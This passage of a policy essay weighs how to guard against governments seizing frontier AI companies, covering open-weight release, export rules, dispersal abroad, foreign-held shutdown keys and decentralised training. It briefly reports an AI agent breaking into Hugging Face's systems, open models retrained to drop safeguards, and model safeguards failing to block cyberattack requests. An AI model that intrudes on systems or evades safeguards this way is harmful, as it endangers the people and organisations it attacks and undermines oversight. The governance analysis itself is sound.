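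Any member of the technical staff could trigger a short pause in training, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Staff could also send objections to an independent panel through a representative who kept their names secret. A special inspector general could audit the project, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe without having to defend the project's decisions. Most of these ideas come from nuclear power, aviation and existing government agencies.

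The board would be only as independent as the law and the president allowed. One of Hastings-Woodhouse's models for it is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the president appoints with the Senate's approval. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in a single night in January 2025 and a member of the commission that June. Board members who feared dismissal might hesitate to stop a project the president wanted to finish.

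The safeguards also mainly address accidents. Hastings-Woodhouse excludes concentration of power from the plan and limits the board to technical safety as far as possible. The board could stop a model that might escape human control, but it would have no clear authority over a president who used a well-behaved model to spy on political opponents. Sharing control among several democracies, as Forethought suggests, would fill some of this gap, because the other governments could object if one became authoritarian. Giving Congress and the courts access would fill more of it, provided they could use the AI themselves and not just receive reports about it.

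### When preventing seizure is worth a cost

A measure that prevents seizure is worth its cost if:

*fall in the chance of seizure × (harm under state control − harm under private control) > cost of the measure*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a measure lowers the chance of a state seizure by 5 percentage points and that state control would do 40 points more harm than private control. The measure is then worth up to 0.05 × 40 = 2 points. But if one in four of the seizures it prevents would have been an improvement worth 60 points, the average harm avoided falls to 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 60 = 15 points, and the measure is worth only 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 points. A measure that blocks every kind of seizure is therefore worth much less than one that blocks mainly the harmful ones.

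State control is likely to do the most harm when one official can order the takeover, courts can't review it quickly, it has no enforceable end date, and the government gains AI that nobody else has. A takeover by a state that already controls the army and can watch its citizens should meet the most resistance, and considerable sacrifices to prevent one seem reasonable.

The case against state control is weaker if the alternative is a private company that no regulator can inspect and that may soon be able to defy the government. It is also weaker if Congress authorises a limited intervention, compensates the owners and leaves other developers and the courts able to object. Preventing that kind of seizure could do more harm than good, so the most valuable protection would stop a president from acting alone but allow a seizure authorised by law.

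## Does the risk of seizure favour releasing model weights?

Open weights are a blunt protection against seizure, because they weaken a takeover that Congress has authorised as much as one that a president orders alone. But a company can publish a file without waiting for a new law or a new competitor, so this is the quickest remedy available. The argument for it has five premises:

1. A government is likely enough to seize a frontier AI company that people should prepare for it.
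2. The main harm would come from exclusive control, with the government having AI that nobody else has.
3. Nobody can recall weights once a company has published them.
4. The public copies would still be good enough to matter when the seizure came.
5. This protection is worth more than the harm that criminals, hostile states and careless users would do with the same file.

If all five are true, companies should publish their best models.

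### What public copies protect against

The events of 2026 make compulsion look likely and appropriation much less so. This weakens the argument for releasing weights, because open weights do little against compulsion. If a government orders a company to retrain its model for the army, copies of the old model on other people's computers don't prevent this. Public copies help most when a government tries to keep a model to itself or to cut people off from it. The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, would hardly have affected a foreign customer who already had the weights and a server to run them on.

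In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A government can use AI for both even if everyone else has the same model, so exclusive control was not the main worry. It matters much more in a coup, because plotters would gain most from AI that their opponents couldn't match. Open weights are therefore mainly a precaution against a rare and very serious kind of seizure that no government has yet attempted.

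The strongest part of the argument is the claim that nobody can recall published weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, and Forkast points out that people can copy them and run them on machines cut off from the internet. The Trump administration considered restricting Chinese models that month. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) noted that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce.

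But a government can make the copies less useful without deleting them. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), officials also considered procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings, and had earlier looked at putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would require Americans to get a licence to use their technology. Banks, hospitals and the cloud companies that run the models for them couldn't ignore such rules, though a hobbyist could.

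### How far behind the public copies are

The best open model was about three months behind the best closed one in December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag by taking each open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale, and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By this method, the lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

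Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI uses its own index of general ability. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested only hacking ability, as did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Both hacking comparisons include GLM, a series of open models from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Ability | Open model | Date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
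| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| General | Average of the leading open models | First months of 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | Autumn 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |

The estimated lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts it at about 8 to 10 months on private tests but 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can tune a model for tests they have seen, so the private figure may be more accurate.

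All these comparisons use closed models that the public can already buy, but a government that seized a company would also get its unreleased models. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December came from such models. The public copies would therefore probably be further behind the government's models than the table suggests.

A few months' lag hardly matters for drafting contracts or translating, but it can matter a lot when hackers compete. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes a test by British and American government evaluators of how far AI models could get through a long attack on a simulated network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the leading American models to step 28.5.

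The gap could also widen after a seizure unless other developers keep publishing models, because the government's version would improve while copies of the published model stayed the same.

### The same weights with more chips

Even if everyone had the same weights, a state with more chips would keep an advantage. A model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes, enough for one copy of Kimi K3 and its users' conversations. A university or a newspaper could rent such a server, but serving the public would take many more servers. If each could handle 100 people at once (a guess, for illustration), a million simultaneous users would need 10,000 servers, or 80,000 chips.

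In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom predicted that computing power would matter more once everybody had the same algorithms. He added that it is easy to buy with existing wealth and somewhat feasible for governments to control. The American government might not need to buy it, since it could try to use the Defense Production Act to reserve capacity at the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute.

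Releasing model weights would reduce a state's advantage more for some tasks than for others. Reading a whole population's messages requires running a huge number of copies at once, so the government with the most chips would keep nearly all its advantage there. But a court's expert checking what a model can do, or a hospital looking for flaws in its own software before an attacker finds them, may need only one copy. Public weights are therefore much more useful for scrutiny and defence than for matching a state's power.

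### Losing the power to refuse

Publishing a model's weights ends any state monopoly on it, but also ends the developer's power to refuse access, because any army can download the model and use it without asking. *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (Sanders and Schneier, March 2026) points out that the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of open-weight models. The Pentagon would therefore have had AI even if every large company had turned it down.

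A licence can forbid military uses, but to enforce it the developer would have to find out about a secret use and then sue. Training the model to refuse such uses doesn't help much either, because anyone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing. Modified versions of open models with almost no safeguards already circulate online.

If Anthropic had published Claude's weights in 2025, the Pentagon could have ignored the company's two restrictions and would have had no reason to threaten it over them. The Chinese and Russian armies could have ignored the restrictions too. Companies and the state act as a check on each other, and a company that publishes its weights gives up its check on the state.

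Supporters of openness can reply that a government has little reason to seize what it can download. In the invented example of when seizure is worthwhile, a comparable open model made the takeover not worthwhile. But the Pentagon already had dozens of open models when it threatened Anthropic, so it evidently did not consider them good enough substitutes. Probably only an open model at the frontier would remove the motive for seizure, and misuse of such a model would also do the most damage.

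Publishing model weights therefore gives some protection against a small group with AI that nobody can match, but it makes things worse if the more likely danger is a government using ordinary frontier AI against its own citizens.

### How a release could bring control forward

A release can also provoke the control it is meant to prevent. Uko reported that the launch of Kimi K3 revived the push in Washington to restrict Chinese models, though the reaction turned out fairly mild. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records that Washington decided against a ban after debating it. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by October the government had not put the developers on the Entity List over allegations that they had copied American models.

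An American company would be much easier to stop, at least before it published. Moonshot AI announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (*Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). If an American company gave the same twelve days' notice, officials would have plenty of time to act, since the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took both models off the market within hours. A company could publish without warning, but it would lose the chance to have outsiders test the model while it could still decide not to release the weights.

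A government that is too late to stop the release of one model's weights can still forbid the next release. The Cairo Review lists restrictions on releasing weights among the controls it expects once Washington moves from gathering information to requiring permission. If one alarming release led to a ban on all later ones, the public would gain a model that soon went out of date and lose access to its successors. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary testing programme doesn't cover open models. A serious attack using an American open model could quickly lead the White House to include them.

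### Export rules on weights

US export rules have so far exempted published model weights. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the first control on model weights in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies needed a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to any country, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, but the control didn't apply to open weights.

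It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, however much compute its developer had used, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. Every better open model would therefore have freed some closed models from the control. This makes sense, because there is little point in guarding a model's weights when people abroad can download a better model. But the rule also gave companies that disliked licences a reason to publish their weights.

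The rule had little practical effect. Before companies had to comply, the department told its officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The law firm Pillsbury later warned clients that the rule was still legally in effect, so companies had to decide how much risk to take.

The exemption is weak protection. The government might forbid publication with a letter like the one on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the free-speech argument from the Bernstein case is weaker for weights than for source code.

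### Do Chinese open models gain?

If American intervention drives users to Chinese open models, diffusion will increase without any American company releasing weights. In *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* (2026), Duffy argued that the blacklisting had made American AI riskier for defence contractors relative to Chinese open models, since no Chinese AI company had received the same label. By then, Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. More than 40 per cent of new models adapted from existing ones were based on Alibaba's Qwen family.

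These figures don't show that intervention caused the shift. Chinese companies had built up most of those downloads before the Pentagon's threats, and their models are much cheaper. The figures also predate the June export order, which affected foreign customers far more directly. The incentive is real, but its size is unknown.

*Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) argues that if the United States banned Chinese models, developers in other countries would keep using them and American researchers would be at a disadvantage. But people who rely on Chinese models as insurance against the US government depend on the Chinese government to allow the next release. By Raschka's measure, without the Chinese models the best open model would be about six months behind the frontier instead of three.

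### Bostrom's analysis of openness

Bostrom considered how openness would affect nationalisation at a time when the leading AI companies still published much of their research. He used "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as practicable. He expected this to make nationalisation less likely, because development would spread over more groups and countries and leave less private material for a government to take. It might also encourage a research culture more hostile to government control.

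Openness about capabilities, by contrast, would make nationalisation more likely, because a government that knew what each company's AI could do would also know when and where to step in. Publishing weights reveals a model's capabilities to everyone, including officials, without passing on the methods for building its successor. Publication should therefore do less to prevent nationalisation than the openness Bostrom had in mind, and could even encourage it.

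Bostrom also used a simple model to show who gains when methods are public. Suppose an advanced AI requires *k* key ideas and each researcher finds any one of them at a rate of *r* a year. The chance that a group of *n* researchers finds all of them within *y* years is:

*P = (1 − e^(−r × n × y))^k*

If *r* = 0.01 and *y* = 10 (invented numbers), a lone researcher has a 9.5 per cent chance of finding any given idea, and a team of 20 has an 86 per cent chance. If success takes three ideas, the team is about 750 times as likely to succeed as the individual. If others have already published two of the three, the team is only about nine times as likely to succeed. Open research therefore helps small groups, and a government would struggle to round up many of them.

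The model leaves out chips, and Bostrom calls it too simple to be realistic. If chips are scarcer than ideas, sharing ideas favours the owners of chips, who tend to be rich companies and governments. This looks closer to the situation in 2026, when only a few companies could afford to train a frontier model. Openness would then shift less power away from states than the calculation suggests.

The main drawback Bostrom saw was a closer race between developers. A developer with rivals just behind it may lose its lead if it adds a safety measure that takes six months to build once the rest of the system is ready, or one that makes the AI run a hundred times slower. With enough close rivals, at least one would probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

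A company could publish its models now and stop once they became dangerous, but Bostrom points out that a company that can reverse its openness hasn't credibly promised to share its later AI. He described OpenAI, then newly founded, as having openness built into its brand, and OpenAI later kept its leading models closed. If a company stopped publishing when its models became dangerous, the public would have no copy of the model that a government most wanted to seize.

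### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the cost of misuse

Misuse is the other major drawback of releasing weights, and the strongest evidence concerns hacking. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block requests for help with cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described a test of GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

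Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July when an OpenAI agent broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, told The Next Web that this was overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He seems right about the hospital, which may take months to install a fix even after somebody finds the flaw.

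Moonshot tried to reduce the danger before it published Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. It also trained a version without these cuts, which makes this an unusually good test of whether the method works. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the models solved these shares of the tasks:

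| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but removed only 9.5 of the 57.2 points that K3.1 Pro would otherwise have gained over K3, or about a sixth. This is probably because attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it. K3.1 Pro nearly matched Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of ordinary coding, and Moonshot would probably have had to sacrifice much of that coding ability to remove the hacking ability completely. Knowledge with fewer everyday uses, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, might be easier to leave out.

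The cuts may also have had little effect on attackers, who could download DeepSeek's model instead. Someone with suitable examples and enough chips could try to train the missing skills back into K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's approach is worth copying because it made the model somewhat less dangerous and left it useful, but it doesn't make the harm from misuse small enough to ignore.

### Weighing protection against misuse

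Publishing a model is a good precaution against seizure if:

*p × s × H > M + R*

- p is the chance that a government gains exclusive control while the published model is still close to the frontier.
- H is the harm that this control would do.
- s is the share of that harm that public copies would prevent.
- M is the harm from misuse that the release adds.
- R is the cost of a closer race and of any stricter controls that the release provokes.

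Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of such a seizure is 4 per cent a year and a published model stays useful for six months, so p is 0.02. If the seizure would do 100 points of harm and public copies would prevent a quarter of it, the release prevents an expected 0.02 × 0.25 × 100 = 0.5 points of harm. Releasing the model is a mistake if misuse and the other drawbacks exceed that. The company would have to publish again six months later to keep up the protection, and accept the drawbacks again.

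The effect of releasing a model's weights depends on how much the model adds to what people can already download. With Kimi K3.1 Pro available, another open model of the same strength adds little protection and little danger. Publishing the best closed model would add much more of both. Nobody has measured either effect, but the results on hacking suggest that the added danger would be greater than the added protection, at least until software companies can fix flaws as fast as models find them.

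### Less than full release

| Option | Does it limit exclusive control? | Can the developer still refuse a use? | Added misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the newest model | Yes, for some months | No | High |
| Publish after a delay | Partly, if the delay is short | Yes, for newer models | Lower |
| Publish safety research | Hardly | Yes | Very low |
| Give outside institutions access | Partly | Yes | Low, if they guard it well |

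Delaying the release gives software companies time to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have it. But the delay can't be very long, because after a year people could already download something better, and the release would protect nobody. Releasing the weights once open rivals have nearly caught up would add little misuse, and if the company were American, the release would make the public less dependent on Beijing's permission. The delay could be somewhat longer for a model that is unusually good at hacking, since open models are further behind at that.

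Publishing safety research does little to limit exclusive control, but there is still a good case for it. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques was unambiguously good, provided that it didn't reveal too much else. If the government later classified a company's work, outsiders would still know how to test a model for hidden loyalties or dangerous abilities, though they would need access to the model to run the tests.

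Companies could arrange that access in advance for courts, universities, Congress and allied governments. If these institutions reached the model through the company's servers, the government could cut them off, as it cut off foreigners in June. Copies on their own computers would be much harder to take away, particularly abroad, though each would be another copy that thieves could steal. Export rules could also hinder this. Under the January 2025 rule, a company would generally have needed a licence to give a closed model's weights to a single carefully guarded laboratory abroad, but not to publish them.

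## Does the risk of seizure favour spreading development across companies and countries?

Publishing a model's weights spreads copies of that model, but its developer is still the only one able to build its successor. Spreading development would go further and could take three forms. A country could keep several frontier companies instead of one. Companies could put their headquarters, data centres or weights in several countries. Or volunteers and small firms could train models together over the internet, so that no single building or company held everything. Only the last two would put development beyond the reach of a single government.

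### One project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare several competing Western projects with a single merged one. A government that seized the leading company and shut down the others would also create a single project, so most of their reasoning applies to seizure.

Their main worry is concentrated power. Rival companies have the expertise to notice wrongdoing at a competitor and a motive to expose it. They also have to sell good models widely to keep up with each other, whereas a single project could keep its best model to itself. A government has limited attention and only one president, so it would probably work much more closely with a single project than with each of several. These differences would make a coup easier with a single project. Lawmakers could require the project to share its models with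 companies that resell them, but it might later drop that policy without competition to keep it in place.

The effects on racing are less clear. Regulation could slow the race between Western companies without merging them, and competition sometimes pushes companies to publish safety research. Pooling all Western chips might lengthen the lead over China and leave more time for a pause, but bureaucracy could erase the gain, and China might pool its own chips. The effect on security is also unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would attract more determined spies.

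Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising is "probably net bad", but stress how unsure they are. They might be wrong if only one project could be made secure, if regulation failed to restrain competing companies, or if China lacked the chips to speed up. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent might accept more concentrated power in return for even a slightly better chance of a careful project.

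The argument about power is the most convincing part, because it doesn't depend on guessing how China would react. But it mainly counts against reducing four companies to one. Adding a fifth would change much less, because the first four can already watch and undercut each other. So the risk of seizure is a good reason to oppose mergers between frontier companies, but a weak reason to subsidise new ones.

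### Refusing a government when there are rivals

Suppose a government offers the same terms to *n* companies, and each independently accepts with probability *q*. The chance that at least one accepts is:

*P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

If *q* is one half, a single company accepts half the time. With four companies, at least one accepts with probability 1 − 1/16, or about 94 per cent. For all four to refuse the government half the time, each would have to refuse about 84 per cent of the time.

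Real companies watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, and a company that has just seen a rival punished may be more willing to sign. Employees of several companies could make them less willing by campaigning together. If all four companies always made the same choice, the chance that at least one accepts would fall back to 50 per cent.

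Rivals therefore weaken a company's refusal, but they also give the government less need to seize anyone, because it can buy from another company. Whether the public gains depends on what the government wants. If it wants a model for mass surveillance, buying one from a willing supplier works about as well as seizing a company. If the danger is a government with AI that nobody else has, rivals do protect the public, because the willing supplier and its competitors still sell to everyone else.

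This protection depends on the government dealing with the companies one at a time, as it did in the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, noted that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities, so customers could switch. But the Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Officials could quickly send such letters to every American company, leaving customers with no American alternative.

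More companies would still mean more potential plaintiffs. If each of four companies independently had a 50 per cent chance of suing, the chance that at least one would sue would be 94 per cent, and a ruling against a general order would usually help them all. Customers can sue as well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a challenge that a company called Legion Legaltech filed against the June order on 23 June. The government lifted the order a week later.

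### Could an American company leave?

A company that feared its own government might try to move to another country. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, argues that the president could easily stop it. To become independent, the company would have to take its chips, money, staff and intellectual property with it, and the government has some power over each of these.

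Moving chips out of the country counts as an export even if the company doesn't sell them, so the president could forbid it under existing export rules. Smuggling wouldn't work on this scale, since smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time and a frontier company would need to move millions. Buying new chips abroad would not be much easier, because foreign manufacturers rely on American equipment and software, and the government could threaten to cut off any manufacturer that supplied the company.

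The US government can block money just as easily. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad freeze assets and stop transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. Almost any relocation would involve such transactions. Big international banks want to keep doing business in the United States, so they would probably refuse even to handle the company's payroll. Redwood Research thinks the recent ruling against President Trump's tariffs leaves this power intact, because tariffs are taxes, not bans.

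The weights are the least certain case. Redwood Research says that taking them abroad would be illegal and hard to hide, since a powerful model would appear without a training run to explain it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* doubted that any export restriction covered weights. That doubt now has a stronger formal basis, because in November 2026 the Commerce Department removed the export classification for weights that the Biden administration had created, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But the letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 imposed a licence requirement on those models without relying on that classification, so officials could probably do the same to a company preparing to leave. The company might argue, as one litigant has about Fable 5, that weights are "informational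 materials", which the emergency powers law exempts. But that argument wouldn't help against the separate export rules.

Researchers can leave one by one. Commenters gave the example of Mistral, a French company that has hired many former Meta and Google DeepMind staff without objection from Washington. The post's author agreed that people could leave but said they couldn't bring enough chips, money or intellectual property to stay at the frontier. A lack of money might stop them even without any government action. One commenter cited Crunchbase figures showing $340 billion of American venture investment in 2025, compared with $58 billion in Europe. Others couldn't think of a country rich enough to host a frontier company and independent enough to resist American pressure.

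The November rule also makes moving less attractive. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States. An American company can therefore build in Singapore fairly easily, but would lose the exemption if it moved its headquarters there.

Redwood Research's argument is convincing for an established company. None of these powers needs a new vote in Congress, whereas nationalisation probably would, so the government could stop a company from leaving long before it could nationalise the company. The argument is less convincing for a young company with little to move.

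Manus, a Chinese company that makes an AI agent, got its offices out of China by moving early, but Beijing could still stop it from selling itself to an American buyer. Its parent company started with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, then laid off its staff in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion. China's planning agency then ordered the two companies to undo the sale, even though the parent company was by then incorporated in Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that Manus told users in August 2026 it was returning to independent operations.

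### Data centres and keys abroad

Instead of relocating, a company could keep some data centres and copies of the weights abroad, as Bostrom suggests in the proposal for open global investment. A government might be less inclined to seize the company's domestic assets if it knew it could not seize those abroad. If it did so anyway, the host countries could, as a last resort, seize the assets on their territory.

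Spreading development across countries works better for data centres than for weights. A copy of the weights in Norway doesn't stop the American government from taking the copy in California, though it does stop the government from becoming the only holder. If the government seized data centres in America, it still wouldn't get the computing capacity in Norway. Research offices abroad could also help, because researchers who lost their American visas could carry on working there. According to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026), Anthropic warned investors in October that the government might target its employees' visas.

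Bostrom also proposes giving foreign countries a way to switch off data centres inside the United States. Each of *M* countries would hold a cryptographic key and use it to send the data centres a signed message at regular intervals. The machines would keep running only while at least *N* of the messages arrived. The number of countries that could halt them by staying silent is then:

*H = M − N + 1*

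With nine countries and four required messages, *H* = 9 − 4 + 1 = 6. If five countries stop sending messages, the other four can keep the data centres running. If a sixth stops, only three messages arrive and the data centres shut down until the countries are satisfied. Any six of the nine can therefore halt a seized company, but no single country can extract concessions by threatening to halt it alone.

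Choosing *N* involves a trade-off between stopping a seizure and avoiding accidents. For illustration, the table assumes that each country independently objects to a seizure with probability one half, and that in normal times each fails to send its message 10 per cent of the time.

| Messages required | Countries needed to halt | Chance that a seizure leads to a halt | Chance of a halt by accident |
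|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.2% | Almost zero |
| 4 | 6 | 25% | 0.006% |
| 7 | 3 | 91% | 5% |
| 9 | 1 | 99.8% | 61% |

If only four messages are required, the United States needs to keep just four of the nine countries on its side, and it is good at putting pressure on allies. Requiring seven would make the threat much more serious, but it would also cause shutdowns nobody wanted.

A government that held the buildings could try to disable the lock by replacing the software that checks the messages. It could also copy the weights to a data centre without such a lock. The keys would therefore protect computing capacity better than they protected the model, and only if the lock were built into the chips themselves.

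Spreading assets abroad also creates risks. Every extra copy of the weights is another target for thieves, and a company may know less about the guards and staff at a foreign site. The host government could also seize the assets. The Netherlands took control of Nexperia from its Chinese owner, and a country that hosted a large share of a frontier company's chips might be tempted to do the same in an emergency. A company with assets in four countries would be less likely to lose them all, but more likely to lose some.

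Washington might also react before the transfer was complete. Redwood Research expects a substantial backlash even if a company moves its staff and data centres gradually. Foreign-held keys to machines that the American army might come to depend on would alarm officials much more, so the keys seem workable only if the government agrees to them. A government that has no wish to seize anything today might agree in order to reassure investors about its successors, because the keys would make a promise not to seize harder to break. But agreeing would mean giving other countries power over American infrastructure, which no recent American government has shown any sign of being willing to do.

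Export law also restricts moving weights abroad more than it restricts serving customers abroad. Harvard Law Review concludes that giving a foreigner access to the weights probably counts as releasing technology, and so as an export. Letting someone send questions to a model over the internet probably doesn't count, it argues, because the user never sees the weights and the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service. Rozenshtein points out that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it. A company that moved its weights abroad to escape seizure would therefore give the government its clearest legal ground for stopping the move.

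Data centres in allied countries still seem worthwhile where a company would build them anyway for cheap power or to be near customers. The protection against seizure is then an added benefit, and officials have less reason to see the move as an attempt to escape it.

### Training over the internet

Decentralised training would do away with the large data centre altogether. The main obstacle is communication. In ordinary training across several sites, each site holds a copy of the model and works through different data. After every batch the sites exchange gradients, the corrections that each site has calculated for the weights. For a model with *W* weights, sent and received at *b* bits each over a connection of speed *s*, every exchange takes:

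*t = 2 × W × b ÷ s*

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies this to DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion weights. At 32 bits per weight and a typical home upload speed of 60 million bits a second, one exchange takes about eight days. Training needed about 235,000 exchanges, so it would have taken roughly 5,000 years.

Researchers have found several ways to reduce this delay. With a method called DiLoCo, each site trains alone for up to 500 steps before sharing its accumulated corrections, with only a small loss in performance. Sites can also round each correction from 32 bits to 4, send only the largest ones, or keep calculating while they send. Training alone for 500 steps and rounding to 4 bits would together reduce the traffic 4,000-fold, cutting 5,000 years to about 15 months. Another approach splits the model's layers between machines,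 so nobody needs a computer big enough for the whole model.

However, going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the computing power, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing power as one data centre for the same result. Epoch AI still expects much larger runs to be technically possible, though developers haven't yet tested all these methods together at scale.

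The bigger difficulty is finding enough chips. By the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ computing operations. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a group called Covenant AI trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, that took about 5 × 10²³ operations. Grok 4, xAI's frontier model of 2025, took about a thousand times as many, or 5 × 10²⁶, based on a comparison in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* The gap to the newest models of late 2026 is probably wider.

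A later run, Orion-100B, used a larger model, with 100 billion weights. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that it ran at about 65 per cent of the speed of an equivalent data centre. But it used only 48 A100 chips, an older Nvidia design, and at the reported efficiency they would need more than three years to match the computing behind Covenant AI's model. The chips were in five data centres in the United States, according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*. Covenant AI's run depended on about 20 participants with eight expensive chips each. To stop either run, a government would have had to act against far fewer sites or participants than the word "decentralised" suggests.

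Epoch AI calculates that the compute used for training over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier training. If both trends lasted, which Epoch AI doubts, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have trained a model with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, far fewer than Grok 4 used. A network as well funded as Bitcoin's could reach about 3 × 10²⁷, but its participants would need a comparable reason to pay for it.

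Decentralised training therefore can't replace a frontier company, but it could keep open models useful for longer after a seizure, because volunteers could train an existing model further even if they couldn't train a successor from scratch. Prime Intellect, a company that builds decentralised training networks, has already done this with a model of 32 billion weights, using more than 800 machines. Most of the machines only produced trial answers for the model to learn from, which ordinary hardware can do over slow connections.

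Frontier companies can use the same methods to train one model across several of their own distant sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), from Google DeepMind, presents a new version that needs less bandwidth between data centres and copes better with hardware failures. That could make the dispersal Bostrom suggests more practical, since a company could train across several countries without any one country holding enough chips to continue alone. But one company would still own and direct the sites, so a government could start by seizing its headquarters. A state that had seized several companies' data centres could also use the methods to link them.

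### The cost to security and to slowing down

A thief who wants a frontier model only has to break into the least careful developer that has one. Each additional developer makes theft somewhat more likely, especially if new developers spend less on security than the leaders. Hadshar and Davidson think the American government could remove much of this risk by providing strong security to several companies or requiring it of them. That seems right, but either approach would bring intelligence agencies into every company's buildings and networks, making a later seizure easier.

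Spreading development also makes it harder to slow down, because a company that pauses to test safeguards may lose its lead to a less careful rival. A voluntary pause by every company becomes less likely as the number of companies grows. If each company would independently join with probability 0.9, every company in a group of four would join about 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for a group of ten.

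The companies seem to know they need help with this. Clark reports a 2026 statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The signatories included chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

A government that can order every company to stop can make a pause work, and it could use much the same power to seize them. It keeps this power if development is spread over several companies in one country, but loses some of it if development is spread over several countries, and a pause would then need a treaty. Training over the internet could eventually escape this power altogether, because regulators find large training runs by looking for large data centres. The networks that train this way have a thousandth of the frontier's computing power, so they are not yet a serious gap in oversight,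 but they would become one if they kept growing faster than the frontier.

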